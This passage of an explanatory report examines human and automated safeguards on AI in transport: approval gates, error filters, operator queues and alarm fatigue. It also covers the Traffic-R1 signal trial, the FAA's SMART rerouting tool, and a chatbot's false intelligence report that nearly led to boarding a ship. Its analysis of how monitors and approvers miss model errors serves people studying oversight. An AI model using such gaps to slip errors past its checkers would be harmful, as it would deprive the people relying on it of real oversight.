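| A major incident | The filter's response time and the operator's attention | Catch rates from a simulation at the highest recorded workload |
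| One model drafts and reviews | The draft and the second-model review | The reviewer's miss rate on the first model's real errors |

Engineers can search for such causes by examining each exchange between a person and the software. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (2025) does this for a hypothetical tool that schedules runway use. Analysts list every exchange and ask how it could go wrong. For example, the controller might not understand the proposed landing sequence. The analysts then trace the consequences up to the controller's decision to follow the tool or her own judgement.

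Many safety cases rely on a person taking over when something breaks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives this as an example of a dependability argument, in which the design ensures that a faulty system falls back to a safe state and hands over control. In the motorway centre, that argument would fail if the fault were in the register and the operator had no other way to learn about closures.

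Catch rates can also drift while the software stays the same. Roadworks change the network, patrol officers start to use a new ticket format, and operators grow used to the assistant. The safety case should therefore include a schedule of planted-error tests and state which test results would require suspending the system.

A model update can undermine the case even when the new model is better. Suppose an update removes all 50 conspicuous errors a month and leaves the 50 plausible ones, halving the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. If the centre still assumed the old catch rates of 80% for the filter and 30% for the operators, it would expect the number of wrong plans on the road to fall from 14 to 7. But the filter catches only 30 of the 50 plausible errors, so its catch rate drops to 60%. It passes 20 errors, the operators catch 6 of them, and 14 still reach the road.

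Ghanem wants developers to measure joint failure again after every change of model, supplier or fine-tuning. Some evidence remains valid after an update, since a fixed rule gives the same result on the same draft whichever model wrote it. But the share of errors that the rule catches has to be measured again, because it depends on which errors the new model makes. The safety case should therefore name the exact model version it covers and list the tests that the centre must repeat before a new version goes live.

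## What do gates and filters cost in time, staff and autonomy?

Every check delays a proposal, even a correct one. An approval gate also takes the operator's attention away from cameras and phones, and it limits how many systems one operator can oversee, because she can answer only a limited number of requests an hour. A filter's false alarms hold back sound plans. A faster model shortens the delay but does not reduce false alarms.

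### How much time does the software leave?

VLMLight's emergency reasoning takes up most of a 13-second phase window, and Wang and colleagues report that describing the camera images is the slowest step. At Songdo, the slowest junction, a full emergency decision takes 11.48 seconds, during which an ambulance at the simulation's speed limit of 50 km/h covers about 160 metres. Describing the images takes 5.12 of those seconds and the final legality check 0.51, so dropping the check would save little. Even a routine decision comes only after the software has spent almost 6 seconds describing the images and choosing between routine and emergency control.

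Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLight*, timed a language model that reads vehicle counts instead of images. Their 13-billion-parameter model took 3.53 seconds to answer for one junction and 6.62 seconds for 20 at once. GPT-4 took 8.60 and 12.95 seconds. Li and colleagues point out that these times exclude sensing, validation, communication and the signal equipment's own response.

Newer models are faster. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive chat models and two typed decision models in a traffic simulation with a decision every five seconds. Typed decision models pick from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each instead of writing a reply. For comparison, the table includes a small trained controller from *FitLight* (2025), which contains no language model and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap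 single-board computer.

| System | What the timing covers | Typical time | Slowest 5% of calls take at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMLight | Camera images to checked phase | 9.35–11.48 s | Not reported |
| LLMLight, 13-billion model | Answer for one junction | 3.53 s | Not reported |
| Fast chat models, 2026 | One call | 0.88–1.77 s | 1.63–3.55 s |
| Typed decision models, 2026 | One call | 0.28–0.68 s | 0.52–1.61 s |
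| FitLight | One phase decision | 0.00005 s | Not reported |

A single call to any of the 2026 models would usually fit into five seconds. But Zhang and colleagues made one call per junction, one after another. At their median speeds, three of the four chat models would take more than five seconds to cover a network of four junctions this way. Running the calls in parallel could avoid this.

The fastest models did not always control traffic well. On a network of three real junctions in Cologne, a conventional rule that compares queues produced an average wait of 0.98 seconds. The two typed models averaged 4.76 and 62.83 seconds, with large differences between runs. At a single junction, one typed model's average wait rose from 3.65 to 296.70 seconds when the researchers listed the readings by lane instead of grouping them by signal phase. An agency that switches to a faster model therefore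 has to test the model's decisions again.

Suppliers may also quote the time to the first token (a word or part of a word), which can be much shorter than the time to a complete answer. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) reports a median of 28 milliseconds to the first token for a model that diagnoses charger faults. The model generates about 38 tokens a second, so a 200-token explanation would take about another five seconds.

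Automatic checks can add or save time. According to *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet retry failed timetable queries raised its accuracy from 84% to 93% and its response time from 12.5 to 18.5 seconds. With GPT-4o, the version that allowed retries was more accurate and faster, taking 17.2 seconds instead of 20.7.

When a person has to approve the result, their reading time usually matters more than any of these differences. Li and colleagues note that validation and operator review can take longer than running the model. If the motorway operator needs two minutes to check a detour, cutting the model's time from ten seconds to one barely changes when the signs light up.

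### One approver and a growing queue

Suppose one operator needs 40 seconds on average to answer a request, so she could answer 90 an hour if she never paused. Requests arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the standard queueing model for this situation, the average wait before she starts on a request is

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average time per request and ρ is the share of her time that requests take up. At 45 requests an hour, ρ is 0.5 and the wait is 40 seconds. At 81 an hour, ρ is 0.9 and the wait is 6 minutes.

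| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Requests that wait more than 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50% | 40 seconds | 5% |
| 72 | 80% | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 33% |
| 81 | 90% | 6 minutes | 57% |
| 86 | 96% | 14 minutes | 78% |

When the number of requests rises by 80%, from 45 to 81, the wait becomes nine times as long. The operator can't use idle minutes to work on requests that haven't arrived yet, so she falls behind during a run of long cases, and the busier she is, the less spare time she has to catch up. If every request took exactly 40 seconds, the average wait would be half as long.

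If the gate closes after three minutes, as in the earlier approval-screen example, most requests would be at risk of expiring unread at 81 requests an hour. The share that actually expired would be lower, because expired requests shorten the queue, but the fallback would still take over many times without anyone having looked at the draft.

At 81 requests an hour, a second approver who shares the queue cuts the average wait from 6 minutes to about 10 seconds. That gain disappears if the centre requires both people to approve every draft, because each then has to read all 81.

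### How many systems can one person oversee?

The same arithmetic gives the oversight ratio, the number of systems per person. If each road section sends three requests an hour, 15 sections produce 45 requests and 27 produce 81. One operator could theoretically handle 30 sections, but at 27 requests already wait six minutes. To keep waits short, a centre has to leave her idle for much of the hour or give her other work that she can drop at once.

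Larger teams can work closer to full capacity. Ten approvers sharing a queue of 810 requests an hour are each busy 90% of the time, the same as the single operator with 81 requests an hour, but the average wait is only 27 seconds. When one approver gets a long case, the others continue to take requests from the queue.

This advantage depends on the requests being unrelated. A storm, a power cut or a failed data feed triggers requests from every section at once, so all ten approvers fall behind. Suppose the rate for one approver jumps from 45 to 120 an hour for an hour. She can answer 90, so about 30 requests are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the next to arrive waits about 20 minutes. Even if the rate then drops straight back to 45, she needs another 40 minutes to clear the backlog. By then many of the drafts will describe conditions that no longer exist.

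*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) examines staffing for remote operators of driverless vehicles, who each support many vehicles but only when those vehicles need help. Its queueing model assumes that requests arrive in large groups, as happened when confirmation requests from robotaxis backed up during a power cut in San Francisco. If 30 requests reach one approver at once, the last waits more than 19 minutes even if the rest of the day is quiet, so staffing for the average hour would not account for such delays.

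Wrong drafts are also most likely to do harm during a regional disruption, because roads are full and records lag behind events. A centre can put the most severe cases first, or combine requests with the same cause into one decision. But if the operator closes 30 slip roads with a single approval, one mistake affects all of them. A regional plan that engineers have checked in advance would be safer.

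### Moving the filter's threshold

A stricter filter lets fewer errors reach the operator, but each additional error it catches brings more false alarms than the last. In the previous example, the filter flagged 80 of 100 wrong drafts and 190 of 1,900 correct ones in a month. The table shows what the same filter would do at other thresholds if its scores for correct and wrong drafts follow bell curves of equal width. The last column assumes that an operator spends 40 seconds on each flagged draft.

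| False alarm rate | Wrong drafts flagged | Correct drafts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Time to review the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 19 | 69% | 41 minutes |
| 5% | 68 | 95 | 42% | 1.8 hours |
| 10% | 80 | 190 | 30% | 3.0 hours |
| 20% | 90 | 380 | 19% | 5.2 hours |
| 40% | 97 | 760 | 11% | 9.5 hours |

Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches 26 more errors and adds about 3 false alarms for each one caught. Raising it from 20% to 40% catches only 7 more and adds 54 false alarms for each. The second increase may be worthwhile for messages that reopen a lane, but hardly for the wording of a delay notice, so the centre should set a separate threshold for each type of action.

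If the software discards flagged drafts instead of sending them to the operator, the centre saves review time but loses the correct plans among them. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it loses 190 correct plans a month, which the software replaces with slower stored plans or not at all. Only a better filter, or one with access to more data, can catch more errors without discarding more correct plans.

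### Do people stop listening to false alarms?

In the laboratory, frequent false alarms make people less responsive. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a task and interrupted them with alarms that varied in how often they were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true.

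If the motorway operator did the same and chose at random which flags to take seriously, she could stop fewer errors with a more sensitive filter. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the filter would flag 68 errors and she would stop about 28 of them. At 40%, it would flag 97 errors, but she would take only 11% of the flags seriously and stop 11 errors.

Records from real air traffic control are more reassuring. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 conventional conflict alerts from American en-route centres. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

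These controllers were already watching the aircraft and could judge an alert at a glance. A flag on a language model's draft may concern a bridge that the operator can't see, so she would have to open a register to find out whether the flag is justified. She is probably in a position more like that of the students, who had little other information to judge by. A filter can make its flags easier to judge by identifying the flagged claim and showing the record that contradicts it, such as "Mill Bridge: closed since 21:00".

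### Which skills does approval wear down?

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation takes over the routine work through which people learn, then leaves them the cases it cannot handle. This problem still applies to approval gates. An operator who approves detours all year gets practice at checking them but not at designing them, which she has to do when the assistant fails in a storm.

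Thinking skills may fade faster than manual ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who said they let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

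Planning a detour is also mainly a thinking task, so the finding is a warning for control rooms, though the study included only 16 pilots and did not follow them over time. Removing the gate would make the problem worse, because operators would no longer practise checking plans either. A centre could instead have each operator plan a few incidents a month without a draft, and record the time taken and the quality of the plan. If results fell, that would show that slower or worse planning when the assistant fails will partly offset the time it saves.

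### When is checking cheaper than deciding?

Yi's objection to approving every decision by hand holds if checking takes as long as doing the work, but many plans are easier to check than to make. If an operator rejects a share r of drafts and then has to plan those cases herself, the assistant saves her time only when

t(check) < (1 − r) × t(plan).

Suppose the reviewer takes eight minutes to plan a detour herself and two minutes to check one drafted by the assistant. If she rejects one draft in ten and plans those detours herself, she averages 2.8 minutes per incident. If a thorough check took seven and a half minutes, her average would be 8.3 minutes, and she would be quicker without the assistant.

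| Task | Is checking cheaper? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | Yes, with a closure register | Looking up the roads on one route is quicker than comparing many routes |
| Delivery routes | Yes for feasibility, no for quality | Software can test every limit, but finding out whether a better plan exists means solving the problem again |
| Traffic database query | Only for someone who can read the code | A wrong query can return a plausible figure |
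| Incident summary | Yes for stated facts, no for omissions | Finding what is missing means reading all the reports |
| Aircraft separation | No | The controller has to work out the same geometry |

A quick check is also easy to skip. An operator who approves a detour in ten seconds without opening the register saves even more time, and her manager could not tell from the time records or the formula that she had skipped it.

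Li and colleagues want trials that compare an assistant with the existing interface on the same tasks and measure workload, correction time and whether operators detect errors. If a trial measured only the time per incident, operators who approved outputs carelessly would score better than those who checked them.

### When have operators relaxed a gate?

Li and colleagues sorted 127 reports on road and transit models. None of the reports documents sustained routine operation, so none describes an agency relaxing a gate after long use. Examples of that come from other kinds of automation.

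After the San Francisco backlog, the robotaxi company Waymo said it was refining its confirmation checks to suit its larger fleet. It had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early deployment. Waymo pointed out that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals on the day of the power cut. This shows experience with unlit signals, but the total includes crossings made after a request for help, so it can't show how safe the cars would have been without help.

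The US Air Force stopped requiring the pilot's approval for one emergency manoeuvre. Older systems warned F-16 pilots that they were about to hit the ground but relied on them to pull up, which a pilot who had passed out could not do. From 2014, the Air Force installed software that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up automatically. Engineers had tested in flight whether it prevented crashes and whether it interfered with low flying that pilots considered safe. The software activates only when a pilot would have almost no time left to react, performs one fixed manoeuvre, and can be overridden by the pilot.

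A motorway assistant chooses among far more actions, so its centre would have to relax the gate one action at a time. Adding a "slow down" warning from a fixed template is a reasonable first candidate. The evidence for relaxing the gate should include tests of the filter on planted errors with no operator checking its output, since a low error rate under supervision may be due to the operator's corrections. The centre should restore the gate whenever the model changes or the filter loses a data source.

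Agencies can also reduce the number of approvals by moving the gate earlier. *EvoSignal* (2026) uses a language model to write signal-control programs offline, and the finished code then chooses phases without calling the model. An engineer can test one program for weeks and approve it once. However, the agency then can't use the model to interpret a new kind of report while traffic is moving.

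## Have these safeguards held in live transport operations?

Hardly anyone has published results from live operations. Of the 127 reports on road and urban transit systems in the survey by Li and colleagues, one covered a live pilot and none documented sustained routine use.

The count misses any agency that uses a language model without writing about it. Li and colleagues searched one publication index, using English search terms, for work from January 2023 to August 2026, then added reports from existing references and targeted checks. Some of the 127 may describe the same experiments. The survey covers road transport and urban transit, so its count of zero does not apply to aviation, shipping or main-line railways.

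Some transit operators may have gone further than the count suggests. Li and colleagues cite a report by the International Association of Public Transport that describes a language-model pipeline for announcements at PostBus, a Swiss bus operator, and a planned upgrade of the Chicago Transit Authority's chat service. A false announcement can send passengers to the wrong stop, but the survey lists the outcomes of live alerts as unmeasured.

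Shorter queues, saved fuel and high acceptance rates are easier to collect than a catch rate, but they can't replace it.

### Six weeks at ten junctions

The one live trial tested Traffic-R1, a language model that controls traffic signals. It has 3 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on the kind of chip found in phones, and it learned in simulated traffic with guidance from experts (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic-R1*). The system coordinates several junctions by passing messages between them. If a message from one junction includes a queue that isn't there, the plan for the next junction may allow for it, so an approver has to compare the plans with detector counts as well as with each other.

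According to Li and colleagues, the trial covered ten junctions on main roads during weekday evening peaks. For six weeks, the signals alternated weekly between the model and manual control. Experts had to approve the model's routine plans and supervised its adjustments during incidents. The mean queue was 31.3 with the model, 9% shorter than the 34.5 under manual control. These figures have no unit, so they could be in vehicles or metres.

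Alternating weeks is a sensible design because it compares the same junctions at the same hours, but traffic can still differ from week to week. A school holiday or a week of dry weather could shorten queues regardless of who ran the signals, and Li and colleagues point out that nobody matched the weeks for demand or estimated the uncertainty.

Six weeks is also a small sample. If there were three weeks of each kind, the model's weeks could have been chosen in 20 ways. Even if those weeks had the three shortest queues, that result would occur by chance one time in 20. The up to 30 evenings can't be counted as independent samples, because evenings in the same week share weather, roadworks and events.

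A more basic difficulty is that the trial compared experts using the model with people working without it, so it cannot separate the effect of expert approval from the effect of the model. The shorter queues, with a mean of 31.3, could be partly due to experts rejecting many poor plans, or the experts could have approved every plan, in which case their review added only delay. A later trial could test this by keeping every rejected plan and running it in a simulation of that evening's traffic. The mean could also hide a few harmful decisions, such as one that left an ambulance waiting for a long time.

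In their abstract, Zou and colleagues go beyond the trial and write that the model is in production, manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day, shortens average queues by more than 5% and halves the operators' workload. Li and colleagues still class it as a bounded pilot and note that it lacks independent corroboration. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a model can stay in service after a trial without anyone documenting how it performs. The 5% and 9% figures could come from different periods or different averages.

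The halved workload could mean that the plans are quick to check or that operators have stopped reading them.

Zou and colleagues also claim that the model transfers unchanged to new road networks and to incidents unlike those in its training. The trial tested this only weakly, because it covered ten junctions during evening peaks over six weeks and serious incidents are rare. An agency in another city would have to repeat the trial on its own roads.

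### Who approves a SMART reroute

The FAA's predictive tool SMART is a much larger live case. Boston-based Air Space Intelligence won the 12-year, $875 million contract in June 2026, and the FAA began using the software on 21 September around the Washington area's three main airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to find congestion before it develops.

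A recommendation goes through several hands before an aircraft flies a different route.

| Step | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FAA specialists in the Washington area | Analyse SMART's data and forward recommendations |
| 2 | Command Center in Virginia | Relays them to air traffic facilities |
| 3 | Local facility | Accepts or refuses |
| 4 | Airline | Accepts or refuses the reroute for its flight |
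| 5 | Controllers | Keep aircraft apart on whatever route they fly |

Accounts differ about who decides at the third step. Ryan says local management does, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution says local controllers do. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, describes a tool for traffic managers, who look after the airspace as a whole. Traffic managers have far more time than controllers, so the strength of this safeguard depends on which of them makes the decision.

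The chain offers at least two clear chances to refuse a reroute, often well before departure. Controllers also remain responsible for separation, so a bad reroute alone is unlikely to bring two aircraft too close together. It could still send a flight towards a storm or too many flights into one sector.

Several approvers give less protection if they all rely on the same information. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says that airlines, other operators and the FAA often plan from different data sources and on different timelines, so conflicts may surface only when a flight is at the gate or in the air. SMART is supposed to give everyone a shared view, which should prevent many late surprises but also removes a disagreement that might have exposed a wrong forecast. If SMART predicts the wrong track for a storm, the specialist, the Command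 Center and the local facility may all see the same error.

An airline dispatcher can use separate weather information when making the decision. But KUNR reports that Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use Flyways AI, a similar tool from the same company. If the two products share a forecasting method, the dispatcher's check may have the same faults. The FAA also plans FMDS, a system that will estimate traffic flows from flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions. It could provide a second estimate of congestion, though both systems use airline schedules, so errors in the schedules would affect both.

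### What 50 accepted proposals can show

According to Delta, FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 SMART recommendations (86%). Delta also told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights accepted reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November. It is unclear whether all 58 recommendations date from that day.

The eight refusals show that local staff do turn proposals down, but not why. A facility might refuse a route because the weather had changed, a sector was short of staff, or someone preferred the usual route. If two of the 58 proposals were poor, the eight refusals could have included both or neither. Even staff who refused eight proposals at random would have stopped at least one of the two about a quarter of the time.

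The 86% figure does not measure how often the software is right, because the specialists and the Command Center may already have removed other poor proposals. Delta's 29 acceptances don't show how often its dispatchers refused, because the number of offers it received is unknown. They would have refused one offer if there were 30, but about half if there were 60.

National figures are also small. The FAA credited SMART with 180 reroutes by 10 November, and its technology chief, Rebecca Guy, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that there had been more than 200. The 29 Delta flights would be about one in seven of those, and because they all came from one city and one day's weather, they are closer to a single test than to 29 independent ones. Even if all 200 reroutes had been independent and harmless, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful reroutes at about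 one in 67.

The average savings of about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight come to roughly 30 hours and 14,400 gallons over 180 flights. El Destape's *Cuál es el país que comenzará a usar IA para reordenar vuelos* notes that the FAA did not specify how it calculated these figures or which period it used for comparison. Any saving is an estimate, because a flight that takes the shorter route never flies the longer one. If SMART's forecast provides the time for the route not taken, an error in the forecast could make a poor proposal look good.

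Two published examples show how much the choice of comparison matters. An Associated Press story carried by WTVF, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, reported that one flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* describes a cargo flight from Tampa that reached Dallas–Fort Worth 12 minutes early after controllers accepted a more southerly route. These may be two flights, or one flight compared first with a longer route and then with its timetable. Outsiders can't check which, because the Department of Transportation didn't give The Dallas Morning News the date or the name of the cargo company.

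### Routes through gaps in the weather

Some of SMART's benefit is supposed to come from allowing flights where the FAA would previously have stopped them. The agency currently closes storm-affected airspace in large rectangles, according to the fact sheet described by WTVF. Storms have irregular edges and may leave narrow corridors between them. SMART forecasts how the weather will affect traffic over time, so planners can use those corridors and reopen restricted airspace sooner.

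As with road signs, lifting a restriction is riskier than adding one, because needlessly opening airspace can put aircraft near a thunderstorm. A single acceptance count for both kinds of proposal doesn't show how many of the riskier ones, which most need checking, were accepted.

Layton and colleagues offered pilots a route between two storms, and the pilots had to judge whether the gap would still be there when the aircraft arrived. SMART's approvers face much the same question. SMART may handle uncertainty better than the program in that study did, but its approvers can answer the question only if the screen shows how uncertain the forecast is or if they can open another forecast.

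A mistake is more likely to cause a delay than a crash. Staff can still change the route before departure, and in the air the pilots can ask to turn away from a closing gap in the weather, though this uses extra fuel and adds work for a controller who may already be busy. Afterwards the flight would look like any other delayed by weather. To find such cases, the FAA would have to compare the forecast behind every accepted reroute with the weather the flight met, and do the same for refused reroutes. Tests that plant errors deliberately should be run in a simulator, not in live traffic.

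### Could SMART hallucinate?

In a letter of 13 October, quoted by WTVF, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. They were concerned that it could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

Predictive AI of the kind FedScoop described at the launch can get a storm's position or a sector's capacity wrong, but it does not generate text that could contain fabrications. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said SMART "uses super intelligence", but that term does not specify the type of model.

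Such a system could still use a language model, for example to summarise weather bulletins or explain a recommendation to a local facility. The FAA could largely settle the question by publishing which components, if any, generate text. Until then, SMART's record provides evidence about people approving automated advice but little evidence about hallucination.

The lawmakers' other concern applies to any software. The experiments with simpler aids showed that even if a tool invents nothing, it can mislead the person who approves its advice.

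In the WTVF story, Mike O'Donnell, a former FAA official who now advises on aviation safety, said he wants a way to verify what SMART produces before wrong information reaches controllers. For a reroute, that would mean checking the proposal against weather and airspace data from outside SMART. Having several people look at SMART's own display would not meet that need.

### From three airports to 22 centres in 50 days

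The FAA extended SMART faster than its critics, and perhaps its own plans, had allowed for.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | SMART starts around three Washington-area airports |
| 9 October | Lawmakers write to ask the FAA to suspend it |
| 13 October | House Democrats request a GAO audit |
| October | SMART reaches the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions |
| 10 November | The FAA extends it to all 22 en-route control centres |
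| 13 November | An unrelated network failure stops flights, officials say |

More than two dozen lawmakers signed the letter asking for a suspension. CNA reported that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train aviation safety staff on the tool. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standard SMART would have to meet before nationwide use. The FAA extended SMART nationwide 50 days after the launch. If the evaluation began at launch, its 90 days would have ended on 20 December. Ryan reports that the November announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

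FedScoop reports that Duffy had promised in September to "slow roll" the tool. In August, according to El Destape, he expected full deployment, carried out in stages, to finish in 2027. Reaching every centre may be only one of those stages, with more functions to follow.

There is a case for moving quickly because SMART only makes recommendations, facilities can refuse them, and each week of delay would forgo any savings. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told the Associated Press that no other country has such a tool in operation. The FAA therefore can't rely on a safety record from abroad, and some of the evidence can come only from using the tool.

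But extending SMART to all 22 centres also removed the best comparison. While some centres still worked without it, the FAA could have compared delays, diversions and controllers' workload at centres with and without the tool in the same storms. It could have randomised the order in which centres joined, so that busy or well-staffed ones did not all come first. Now it has to compare this winter with earlier ones, when weather and traffic were different. It could recover some of the lost information by withholding SMART's advice on randomly chosen days.

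Training matters because human approval depends on the people who give it. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said at the launch that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Front-line safety staff had received limited training and information, according to the House letter. Skitka's second experiment suggests that training should explain the errors people make with automated advice, because simply telling people to verify the advice had little effect.

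The union's absence does not prove that the design is poor. Buckendorf describes the intended users as traffic managers, who do a different job from controllers, and the FAA may have consulted some of them. But controllers have to handle the traffic that a reroute sends into their sectors. WWNO also reports that the FAA is short thousands of certified controllers and that many controllers work mandatory overtime. Tired controllers with full sectors have the least time to question a recommendation.

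Jim Starnes, a Delta dispatcher who speaks for the Professional Airline Flight Control Association, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was too early to know SMART's effect. His members receive the proposed route changes, so records of which changes they refuse, and why, would be among the most useful the FAA could collect.

The ground stop of 13 November is weak evidence against SMART. It raised suspicion because it came three days after the national expansion. The Transportation Department, the FAA and the supplier all denied a link. They had an interest in doing so, but Duffy also gave a specific cause. According to a CNN report cited in Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*, he said a project to replace old copper wire had sent too much data through the network and overwhelmed it. More than a million people faced delays or cancellations.

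The failure shows how one fault in a shared network can affect the whole country, and El Destape describes SMART as running in the cloud. It did not test SMART's advice or the people who approve it. If facilities lose access to SMART, they can presumably plan as they did before September. That fallback is strong today because staff were planning that way a few months ago, but the FAA would need to keep them in practice.

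### Airlines, railways and robotaxis

Airline dispatchers were using Flyways before the FAA had SMART, and their continued use suggests that they find it helpful. That use doesn't show how many poor routes the dispatchers stopped, but an airline could work out much of this from its own records of the proposed route, the dispatcher's decision, the route flown and the fuel burned.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told OPB that none of the agency's facilities can see the whole national airspace in a unified way. This is one reason an airline's record, however good, would not transfer directly to SMART. An airline dispatcher mainly judges how a reroute affects her own company's flight, while the FAA must also judge how hundreds of reroutes affect one another. An error could affect flights that never received a proposal.

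On the railways, CLEARSY's data checks have not yet produced a catch rate for a working line.

The backlog of robotaxi requests in San Francisco involved human approval in live operations. It tested how fast people could respond when many vehicles sent requests at once, but not whether they would notice a hallucination.

### A false finding about a ship's cargo

In one military intelligence case, a language model's false output reached people who were about to act on it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the case for CNN on 18 September. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. This was not a transport operation in the usual sense, since nobody was planning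 the ship's route, but control room staff would recognise how the error spread.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how the claim arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

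*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the account comes from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and one source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

Without those facts, we cannot tell what kind of error this was. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link, misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest, or attached an intercept about another ship to this one. A source-grounding check would have had a good chance of catching an invented link, because no document would have supported it. The check might have missed a misattributed intercept, because the claim would have been linked to a genuine document.

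The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. A raw chatbot answer might have made readers cautious, but a finding in the standard format looked like the work of the usual process. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials treated it as regular intelligence. If the rewrite had kept a source label, the officers planning the boarding would have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

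People stopped the operation at the last human check, apparently because officials asked how the report had been produced. Rereading the finished text would have been much less likely to expose a well-formatted mistake. The check also came very late. An organisation that leaves its careful check until the final minutes relies on having time to stop, and drivers who have already left the motorway, or pilots already flying between two storms, may not have that time.

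One near miss isn't enough to estimate how often safeguards catch errors. Reporters hear about an error when it almost causes a disaster and someone is willing to talk about it. Errors that an analyst deletes or that nobody notices stay out of the news. According to Hindustan Times, officials familiar with the systems told CNN that the US government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information, so its agencies might struggle to count such errors consistently.
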